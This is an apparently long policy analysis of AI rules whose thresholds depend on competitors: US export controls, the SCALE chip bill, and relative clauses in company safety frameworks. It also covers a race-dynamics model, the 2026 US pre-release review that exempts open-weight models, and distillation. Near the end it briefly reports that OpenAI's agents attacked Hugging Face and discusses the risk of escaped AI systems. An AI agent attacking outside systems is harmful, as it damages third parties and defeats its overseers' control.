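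A company could also take another developer's published model, train it further and keep the result closed. The category allowed extra training of up to $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25% of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher. (The bureau's explanation gives $2 \times 10^{25}$, but the figure in the category is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶ and seems to be the intended one.) With the line at $3 \times 10^{26}$, the allowance would be $7.5 \times 10^{25}$, twice the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models from licensing, both by raising the line and by increasing how much extra training others could do on that release without a licence.

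A company that earns its money from access to closed models would almost certainly lose money by releasing an open-weight model just to exempt a closed one. Suppose its closed model was trained on $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and it publishes another model that takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ to match. The closed model becomes exempt, so the company may sell its weights to a buyer in India and store them abroad without the security conditions. But the release also gives that buyer a free alternative and exempts every rival's model below the new line. The company then has little left to sell unless its closed model is clearly better than the open one, which secret methods make possible.

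For a company that would give models away anyway, to weaken competitors or attract developers to its tools, the higher threshold is an added benefit. It could still affect how the company trains its open model. A higher score on the benchmarks in the official combination meant a higher $C^*$, so the company would have a reason to train the model to do especially well on them. Under the EU's definition, a developer wants its model to look weak, and Hobbhahn and colleagues count on concern for its reputation to stop it from making the model look that way. Under the US rule, an inflated score would have both helped the company's reputation and raised the threshold.

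A foreign release would have counted too, because Note 2 refers to the most advanced published model from any country. If a Chinese company had published a model at $C^* = 2 \times 10^{26}$, the US control would have been lifted from American closed models trained on less compute. By the bureau's reasoning this was correct, since China would by then have had the better model. The problem is again closed models that are stronger despite using less compute, or that are weaker overall but lead in a dangerous field. The owner of such a model could have stored it abroad without meeting the rule's security conditions, which would have made it easier to steal.

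In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor the capability gap between open and proprietary models. Monitoring would show officials when the rule's threshold was about to move, but Note 2 gave them no explicit power to exclude a suspicious release from the comparison.

### A simulation of releases that nobody uses

No one has studied how developers respond to a threshold like this, and the closest evidence is a simulation of a different kind of rule. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator decides what each side knows, whether they may exchange free text, and how many rounds their dealings last. In some runs it picks the rules that give the fairest result, and in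 others the most efficient one.

The data come from an existing benchmark in which 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played about 80,000 games of bargaining, buying and selling, and persuasion under 1,320 configurations. Shapira and colleagues used the average results for each pair of models to calculate which models Alice and Bob would choose when neither could gain by switching alone. They then added one model to the available set, let the regulator choose again, and repeated this for every starting set of two to twelve models. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each combination of game type and regulator's aim.

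In the study's main example, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money. With four models available, the regulator's preferred rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules with a fairness score of 0.990. Neither party uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gains from the release because she would have used the model if the rules had stayed the same. The study calls this a "poisoned apple".

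Many releases made one party better off and the other worse off. In up to about 30% of those cases, depending on the game and the regulator's aim, the regulator had changed the rules and neither party used the new model. Such cases became more common when the regulator could also ban one model. Their share rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a regulator that wanted fairness, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with one that wanted efficiency. The regulator can ban a model other than the new one, so a release can change both the rules and which model is banned. The share eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

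These percentages are probably less exact than they look. Each pair of models played an average of about 17 games under each set of rules, and about ten in persuasion, so some of the small differences that make the regulator switch may be due to chance. All the comparisons also reuse the same 13 models. Nobody in the simulation decides to release a model; the calculation adds each one in turn, at no cost, and counts the results. It shows that a release could serve as manipulation, but not that a developer would choose to use it that way. Shapira and colleagues state that they have not measured any deployed market.

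The study's finding that a release can matter without being used carries over to 4E091. A published model that nobody downloaded would have raised $C^*$ as much as a popular one. The export rule would have been easier to exploit in one respect, because its formula was public and a developer could have estimated the new line from benchmark scores, whereas Alice has to predict how a regulator will weigh a whole menu of rules. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the simulated payoffs are shares of a bargain between two parties and leave out the main deterrent in the real case, the cost of giving away a good model. The result about bans also has limited relevance, because the study did not test a power to ignore a release when setting a line.

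### A line tied to China's best chip

A proposal for US chip exports to China uses the same idea, that a control should follow what the other side already has. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the proposal in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under its "rolling technical threshold", US companies could sell chips to China only if they are at most slightly better than the best chip China makes in commercial quantities.

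The letter argued against tying the limit to American progress. The administration had taken that approach when it defended sales of Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. The table compares the rules using an invented example in which the best US chip initially scores 1,000 and the best Chinese chip 300. It gives the strongest chip that each rule would let US companies export. Each change is relative to the first row.

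| What happens | Half the best US chip | 110% of the best Chinese chip | Fixed at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 500 | 330 | 400 |
| Best US chip rises to 1,600 | 800 | 330 | 400 |
| Best Chinese chip rises to 400 | 500 | 440 | 400 |

Under the first rule, Nvidia can raise its own export limit by improving its best chip, which it would want to do anyway. Under the second, only Chinese progress raises the limit, so Nvidia benefits if officials rate Chinese chips highly.

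Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), which caps the limit at 110%. A Chinese chip counts only if its makers produce enough of it to meet at least 25% of annual demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries of concern. If no chip passes that test, the government must refuse all exports. As with Note 2, the limit normally cannot fall. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* describes exports as permitted up to the limit, but the bill does not require the Commerce Department to approve any sale.

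The production test makes the limit hard to raise. One upload of a strong open model could have raised the limit in 4E091, but raising this one takes factories, because prototypes don't count. However, the test also gives a chipmaker a reason to hold back production. Suppose a Chinese company develops a chip that scores 400 when the limit is 330. If it supplies 24% of demand, the limit stays at 330 and its chip is better than anything Chinese customers can legally import. If it supplies 25%, the limit can rise to 440, and the company may face a stronger American competitor. Chinese AI developers would prefer the higher limit, and so might a government that wants more computing power soon. A government that wants independence from US suppliers would prefer large production whatever the limit.

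A second limit in the bill works against the first. The government would by default refuse any sale that gave the countries of concern more than 5% as much AI hardware as is in use in the United States, down from 10% in Moolenaar's letter. Chips made in those countries count towards the total. Chinese companies could therefore keep American chips out by making large numbers of an older design, which would use up the 5% without raising the limit on individual chips.

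AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction in April. Unlike the bill, the policy in force since January is tied to a named product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, under certain conditions. A better Nvidia or Chinese chip therefore doesn't change the policy until the bureau writes a new rule.

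## Company safety policies that depend on competitors

AI developers have also written comparisons with rivals into their own policies. A *safety framework* is a mostly voluntary document in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of these organisations take competitors' models into account, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

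Most of these clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the amount by which a model raises risk above some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the models of a past year, the company's own previous model, or a rival's model. A clause that uses a rival's model is a relative trigger, because the rival's actions can change the company's duties. These clauses mostly decide when a developer may relax duties it has given itself, while the AI Act's comparison decides which developers have duties.

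### What the companies reserve the right to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, attaches the most conditions. If another developer releases a model that has a "High" or "Critical" dangerous capability but lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May 2026. In August, it applied the framework's Critical threshold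 to the coming Astra model in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81% and keep the promise, although the share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 1% to 19%. So the clause's main protection is the condition about overall risk, which is also the hardest to check.

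Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version still allows lower security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption, but only for comparisons with open-weight models.

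Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so the threshold depends on what other models can do. Read literally, this means that if the models of A and B could each help someone build the same weapon, neither is critical, because the scenario could still occur with only the other model. A follower that matched a public model would never reach the level, and the leader would drop below it as soon as someone caught up. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon refer more vaguely to what a model adds to existing tools, which in Microsoft's case explicitly include open-weight models.

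Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024 the condition was much broader, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

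### Anthropic's lead condition

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also pledged in older versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on competitors.

These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the latest wording. Suppose A is Anthropic and is about to build such a model.

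- If A has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If B is close behind, and A has strong evidence that every competitor at this level contains the risk well, A must at least match their safety and delay until it does.
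- If B is close behind and careless, or A cannot tell how careful B is, the policy commits A to no delay.

Under this kind of policy, a follower that catches up can release the leader from a duty, whereas under a distance rule the follower takes on duties of its own. One careless developer near the front is enough to release A, because A's second commitment applies only if all of its close competitors have strong safety measures.

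Anthropic's policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that its rival is lax, so it must keep them when it can't tell. Anthropic may go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. It expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which scenario applies.

If Anthropic considers the risk from AI across the industry high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its policy requires it to publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report. The policy also includes an indexed requirement that Anthropic make a significant effort to match a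 competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. It acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic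 was responsible for that impression.

Critics think this kind of reasoning helps cause the race it describes. Williams and colleagues argued four months before version 3.0 that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for everybody. They and Anthropic both fear that developer, but they disagree about whether one company's restraint changes what others do. If it doesn't, a pause mostly gives the lead to another developer. Anthropic's chief executive believes it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices spread because recruits, customers and the press reward them. He says this works best when that company is in the lead. If so, a leader has a reason to show restraint even when its rivals are close, and the lead condition leaves this reason out.

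The policy had its first real test in November 2026, when version 3.4, dated 8 July, was still current. In October Anthropic had updated its separate list of safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it removed a goal on testing safeguards because it had met the goal early. More importantly, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

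Anthropic may now be about to develop a highly capable model, which would meet half of the lead condition. It probably lacks the lead that the other half requires, because the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. If so, the policy did not require a delay, but Anthropic chose one anyway. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen safeguards, while smaller research runs continued. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) gives the company's estimate of its lead over the big Chinese developers as six to twelve months. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that, but would be half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The delay is evidence that a company will give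 up some of a small lead without a rule requiring it, but it is too short and partial to show much about whether a company would accept a pause long enough to lose first place.

### How far ahead a leader has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of a lead affects willingness to pause. The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, trying to build superintelligence, so applying the results to companies is an inference.

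Each player either races or pauses. A player that pauses can still win, but it takes full precautions and loses 0.15 units of capability relative to one that races. If a racing player wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. The leader's advantage is $\Delta$, in the same units, and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the technology is. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

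$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth $1 - W$, so $W$ is the winner's advantage. The cost of a catastrophe is $C$. With $s = 0.85$ for the safety level of a player that races and $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, the leader prefers to pause beside a pausing rival when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1 - e^{-B})(1-P) - 1,$$

and beside a racing rival when

$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B} - 1)(1-P) - 1.$$

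For the follower, $P$ replaces $1-P$ in both formulas. A bigger lead raises $P$, which lowers the leader's thresholds and raises the follower's. The table uses $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ and shows how bad a catastrophe has to be before each player pauses.

| Lead | Leader, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
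| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always pauses | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both players think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, so $C = 2$. When they are equally strong, each will pause if the other does, and the difficulty is trusting each other to do so. With a lead of 0.1, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses even though the follower races.

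The two leads give different results because pausing sets a developer back 0.15 units. A leader that is 0.1 ahead falls behind if it pauses alone, and its chance of winning drops from 73% to 38%. A leader that is 0.2 ahead stays slightly in front, and its chance drops from 88% to 62%. A small lead can therefore be worse for safety than no lead, because it discourages the follower from pausing but isn't large enough to let the leader pause alone.

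This supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. A leader with a big lead can be careful and still stay ahead, but one with a small lead may not be able to. However, the model has a single round, so the leader's advantage doesn't shrink while it pauses. In practice, if a leader six months ahead stops completely for four months and the follower keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to two months. Anthropic's commitment to delay would lapse once its remaining lead was no longer "significant", a word its policy doesn't define. A follower can therefore end the leader's pause by continuing to race.

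Companies may also be less willing to pause than the states in the model, because $C$ is the harm as the player values it, and a company's owners would bear only a small part of a worldwide catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier, so a market where several developers can prosper should help. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% is an assumption based on surveys of experts, whose answers vary widely.

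### Does matching a laxer rival add risk?

The case for relaxing B's safeguards is that they protect nobody if anyone can already get help with a weapon from C's model. The US export exemption rests on similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable, and then ask what B would have to know.

B would first have to know that C's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, B may have little beyond published results, which can be exaggerated or come from different tests. B would then have to know that C's safeguards are weaker, although some of them are confidential and others can't be detected from the model's answers. Competitive pressure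 makes B more likely to overrate the danger of C's model and underrate C's safeguards, and both errors favour weaker safeguards at B.

Applying the lead condition requires even more private information. Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to the unredacted text. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling the threshold requires, and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Anthropic said it had cut material that could help other developers move faster. A rival trying to judge how close Anthropic was to the threshold would have had only the public version, and Anthropic presumably sees no more of its rivals' research.

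Even with perfect knowledge of C's model, B would not know whether relaxing its own policy adds risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the change to add no risk: bad actors know about C's model, they can easily switch to it, and they get no extra help from using both models together. Suppose the first condition fails because, of 50 groups that want to build a weapon, 40 would find and use C's model and the other 10 know only B's. If B relaxes its policy, the number of groups with help rises from 40 to 50. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition the least likely to hold, because people can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

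The argument fails more clearly for accidents, where harm grows with the number of people exposed. In an invented example, C has 20 million users and weak safeguards, and 10 in every million users are seriously harmed each year, say by following dangerous medical advice. B has 100 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate to 2 per million.

| | Harmed by C's model | Harmed by B's model | Total |
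|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps its safeguards | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| B stays slightly safer than C (9 per million) | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| B matches C (10 per million) | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Total risk triples when B becomes as risky for each user as C, even though C was already on the market. Keeping B slightly safer than C, the approach OpenAI promises, barely reduces that total.

B could reply that strict safeguards drive users to C, where they are less safe. Each million users who leave B for C add 8 harmed people. If B relaxes its safeguards to match C's and keeps all 100 million users, 800 more people are harmed. B's strictness would do as much harm only if every user left for C. The reply can work for a company worried about revenue, but in this example it never justifies relaxing on safety grounds.

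The medical advice example is limited because company frameworks cover severe or catastrophic harm, and bad medical advice usually falls under other policies. The three conditions about misuse matter more for weapons than the number of ordinary users does, but the number of risky models directly affects the risk of losing control over an AI system. In the brief's example, one model carries a 1% chance of such an event and a second roughly doubles that chance, not counting what two escaped systems might do together.

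Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode even if every assessment were correct. The first is a sudden erosion after a single company defects. An open-weight release would be the most serious trigger, because it is irreversible and several companies could cite the same model on the same day. The second is a gradual erosion that can happen without any defection. If ten decisions in a row each raise total risk by 3%, which every company can reasonably call small, total risk ends up 34% higher.

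A baseline fixed in the past would prevent risk from building up gradually, because each new decision would count all the earlier increases. Anthropic uses one in its definition of models that could help create new biological weapons. The baseline is what a team could do with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release can't change it. But the policy's commitment to delay does depend on competitors.

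No case of either kind of erosion has been documented among AI developers so far. The brief gives no example of a company using its clause, and OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so one should be visible. In August 2026, OpenAI was working on stronger safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence emerged about Astra's hacking abilities.

### Whether it pays to publish late

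Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. Meta had already released Llama 3.1 405B by then, so outsiders had no published Meta framework against which to judge that release.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 offer a simpler explanation for the date than a reward for waiting. Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed, and seem to have worked to that deadline. No evidence shows that they were waiting to see how much the rules burdened their rivals, or that a framework would have changed Meta's release. Under its later definition, Meta would have had to show only that no catastrophic scenario depended on that particular model.

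Companies that wrote their policies later could start from looser terms. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024. Google added one in February 2025, the same month that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included comparisons with competitors in the first versions of their policies. OpenAI followed in April. All six companies acted within about six months. They may have copied one another or reacted separately to the same competition.

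Publishing early also has advantages. Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium" with customers and recruits, and more influence over later regulation. Amodei says he asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in making this claim, and nobody has measured the effect.

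The law may give a cautious company a reason to delay committing to safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that if a developer recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor, it could find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer that never published a commitment leaves less evidence that it knew of the risk, though a court may still ask why it did nothing about a risk its rivals had described in public.

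## The 2026 US review of closed models and the open-weight exemption

The US government's main programme for checking new AI models before release reportedly exempts any model whose developer publishes its weights. It therefore covers the leading US developers, which mostly sell access to closed models, but not the many fast followers that publish their weights, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

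President Trump set up the programme by executive order on 2 June 2026. Mondaq (2026) traces the order to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to review each model. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

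The final text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark that tests models for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on reaches that level. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a licence or permit requirement.

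Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would get the model about six weeks after the review began.

Developers may feel they have little choice but to take part in the review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns come up afterwards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the programme a "de facto" licensing system.

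### An unpublished line

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for a framework to implement the order. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed it with leading companies on 4 August, and what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts given to reporters around the time of that meeting.

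Ramkumar's sources said the framework covers only closed US models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who gave a similar account. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the exemption includes Chinese open-weight models. The reports agree, but they may share sources.

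The text had not been published when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September or when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and it appears to remain unpublished. It is therefore unknown whether its threshold for coverage changes as the leading models advance.

The order refers to a "threshold" that the NSA director determines. This could be a fixed, secret score on the NSA's benchmark, or it could move with the leading models if "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model of the day. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought that SpaceX and Meta might escape. Those two companies could be too far behind the leaders, or their models could fall short of a fixed score. If SpaceX released a closed model in a year's time that could hack as well as today's best, a fixed threshold would cover it, but a relative one might not.

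The exemption may not be permanent. Drawing on American media, China's state news agency Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. It is unclear how large the jump would have to be or what it would be compared with, just as the main line is unclear.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to keep a model just below the line, because they don't know where it is. But they can ask about models still in development, and the agencies may share their assessments. A developer that asked about a strong version and a weaker one could learn that the line lies between them.

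B would not gain much from knowing. Suppose its new model would earn $400 million a year more than its old one. Waiting out a 30-day review would then cost B about $33 million. B could instead release a version with weaker hacking skills at once and the full model after the review. If the weaker version earned $10 million a month less than the full model, B would lose $10 million instead of $33 million. This would serve the purpose of the review, because the public would get only the less dangerous version until the government had seen the full model. B would have no reason to stay behind for longer than the month.

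A company that makes its money from closed models would not publish its weights to avoid a month's delay, because it would be giving away its product. The exemption probably hasn't turned any closed developer into an open one. It matters to developers that would publish their weights anyway, because their models go unreviewed.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on its Capabilities Index. This lag is the time between the first model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. At the recent rate of improvement of 14 points a year, four months equals about 5 points, much less than the 17-point gap between the follower and the leader in the AI Act example.

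The real gap could be wider. Many benchmarks are public, and developers that train for them get scores that overstate their models' ability. The leaders also have unreleased models, so comparing released models understates how far ahead their research is. And the index covers many subjects, while the US review concerns only hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a more relevant figure in July 2026, when it estimated the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Such tests measure cyber ability directly, but the results depend on the tasks testers choose and the tools and computing power they give each model. A model that breaks into a test network may also do worse against a network that people are defending.

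A single new model could make both figures outdated. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, two months after Epoch's estimate, and The Straits Times describes recent Chinese open models as rivals to the top US models. Dahlkamp and colleagues, however, wrote in August that open models did not yet match the best American ones.

Suppose the NSA starts to review a closed model on 1 January, trusted partners get it on 31 January, and the public gets it on 1 March. If an open-weight model, which goes through no review, matches its hacking skills four to seven months after the public release, anyone can download a model with those skills from some point between 1 July and 1 October. By then, the partners have had five to eight months to find and repair the flaws that the closed model can exploit.

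### What followers take from the leaders

Some of this catching up is distillation. The most detailed public evidence is in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published by Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from partners. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

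If the account is right, copying can start the day after a release. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic identified the companies, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much ability the copiers gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do so.

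The amount of text was small by the standards of AI training. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, a figure assumed here for illustration, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. Copying on this scale would probably have stayed well below the 10% threshold in the 2025 export rule's test for distillation. But a small amount of well-chosen text can still teach a model a lot late in its training, such as how to reason through a hard problem.

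DeepSeek told reviewers of its paper on the R1 model, which the journal *Nature* published in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data contained some text that such models had written. This statement responds to an earlier accusation about one model and does not address Anthropic's 2026 evidence.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a similar accusation in July 2026, when he said that Moonshot had improperly extracted data from US models. The Straits Times reports that he also accused it of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If both accusations are true, it is hard to know how much of Kimi K3's strength comes from copying and how much from better hardware.

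A joint report by two House committees, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees cite federal investigations that identified proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They also complain that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers, but this is an ordinary purchase and a separate source of ability. The evidence that rivals copy is now fairly strong, but there is much less evidence that copying explains most of their progress.

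### If the leaders stopped

The effect of a rule that slows only the leaders depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying them. Followers who depend on the leaders will slow down too, while the leaders will lose ground to followers who make all their own progress.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, roughly estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that if US developers halted, China would take about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and there would be less and less to copy.

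These two estimates imply something about how fast China could move alone. Measure progress in months of normal progress at the frontier, so that today both sides advance by one month per month and the gap stays the same. If the gap is $g$ months and China would need 12 months to close it alone, its pace without new American work to copy is

$$b = \frac{g}{12}.$$

A gap of four months gives a third of its present pace, and a gap of eight months gives two thirds.

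The same numbers give a rough answer for a partial slowdown. If $v$ is the leaders' pace and the followers' pace falls in a straight line from 1 to $b$ as $v$ falls from 1 to 0, the lead shrinks each month by

$$b(1 - v).$$

The table takes a six-month lead, so $b$ is one half, and compares it with followers that need nothing from the leaders.

| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Time to catch up | Time if followers copied nothing |
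|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal | 90% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% of normal | 75% | 2 years | 1 year |
| Halted | 50% | 1 year | 6 months |

In this example, copying doubles how long leaders can go slowly before they lose first place. It also spreads part of the slowdown to developers that no rule covers. A rule that halves the leaders' pace would cut the followers' pace by a quarter.

The straight line is an assumption, and probably wrong in detail. A follower six months behind a halted leader has plenty to copy, so it might move quickly at first and slow down as it gets close. The estimates are the group's judgement, with no calculation behind the one-year figure, and the group wants the United States to slow down. The estimates are also for China as a whole, and a closed American rival that escaped a rule might catch up faster because it would probably start closer behind.

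The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing only American companies can provide at most a year or so of extra time. It suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, so American restraint would last only as long as China stayed behind, much as under Anthropic's lead condition. Once China caught up, the most capable model in the world could belong to a developer the rule doesn't cover.

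The group argues that slowing down wouldn't necessarily give up the US lead. US companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might steal a much stronger model soon after an American company builds it. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, the lead could be larger when it mattered most. The group presents this only as a possibility, and it depends on security improving faster than the lead shrinks.

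### What a month costs

A 30-day review restricts a developer far less than a halt does. It delays release but not research, so the developer can start on its next model while the government tests the current one.

A 30-day delay is long compared with the time a developer usually spends in first place, which has a median of about seven weeks in Epoch AI's data on changes of leader. If the review delayed only one developer, a model that would have led for 49 days would lead for 19. But the review also covers that developer's closest rivals. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all release 30 days later than they otherwise would, their order stays the same and each leads for as long as before.

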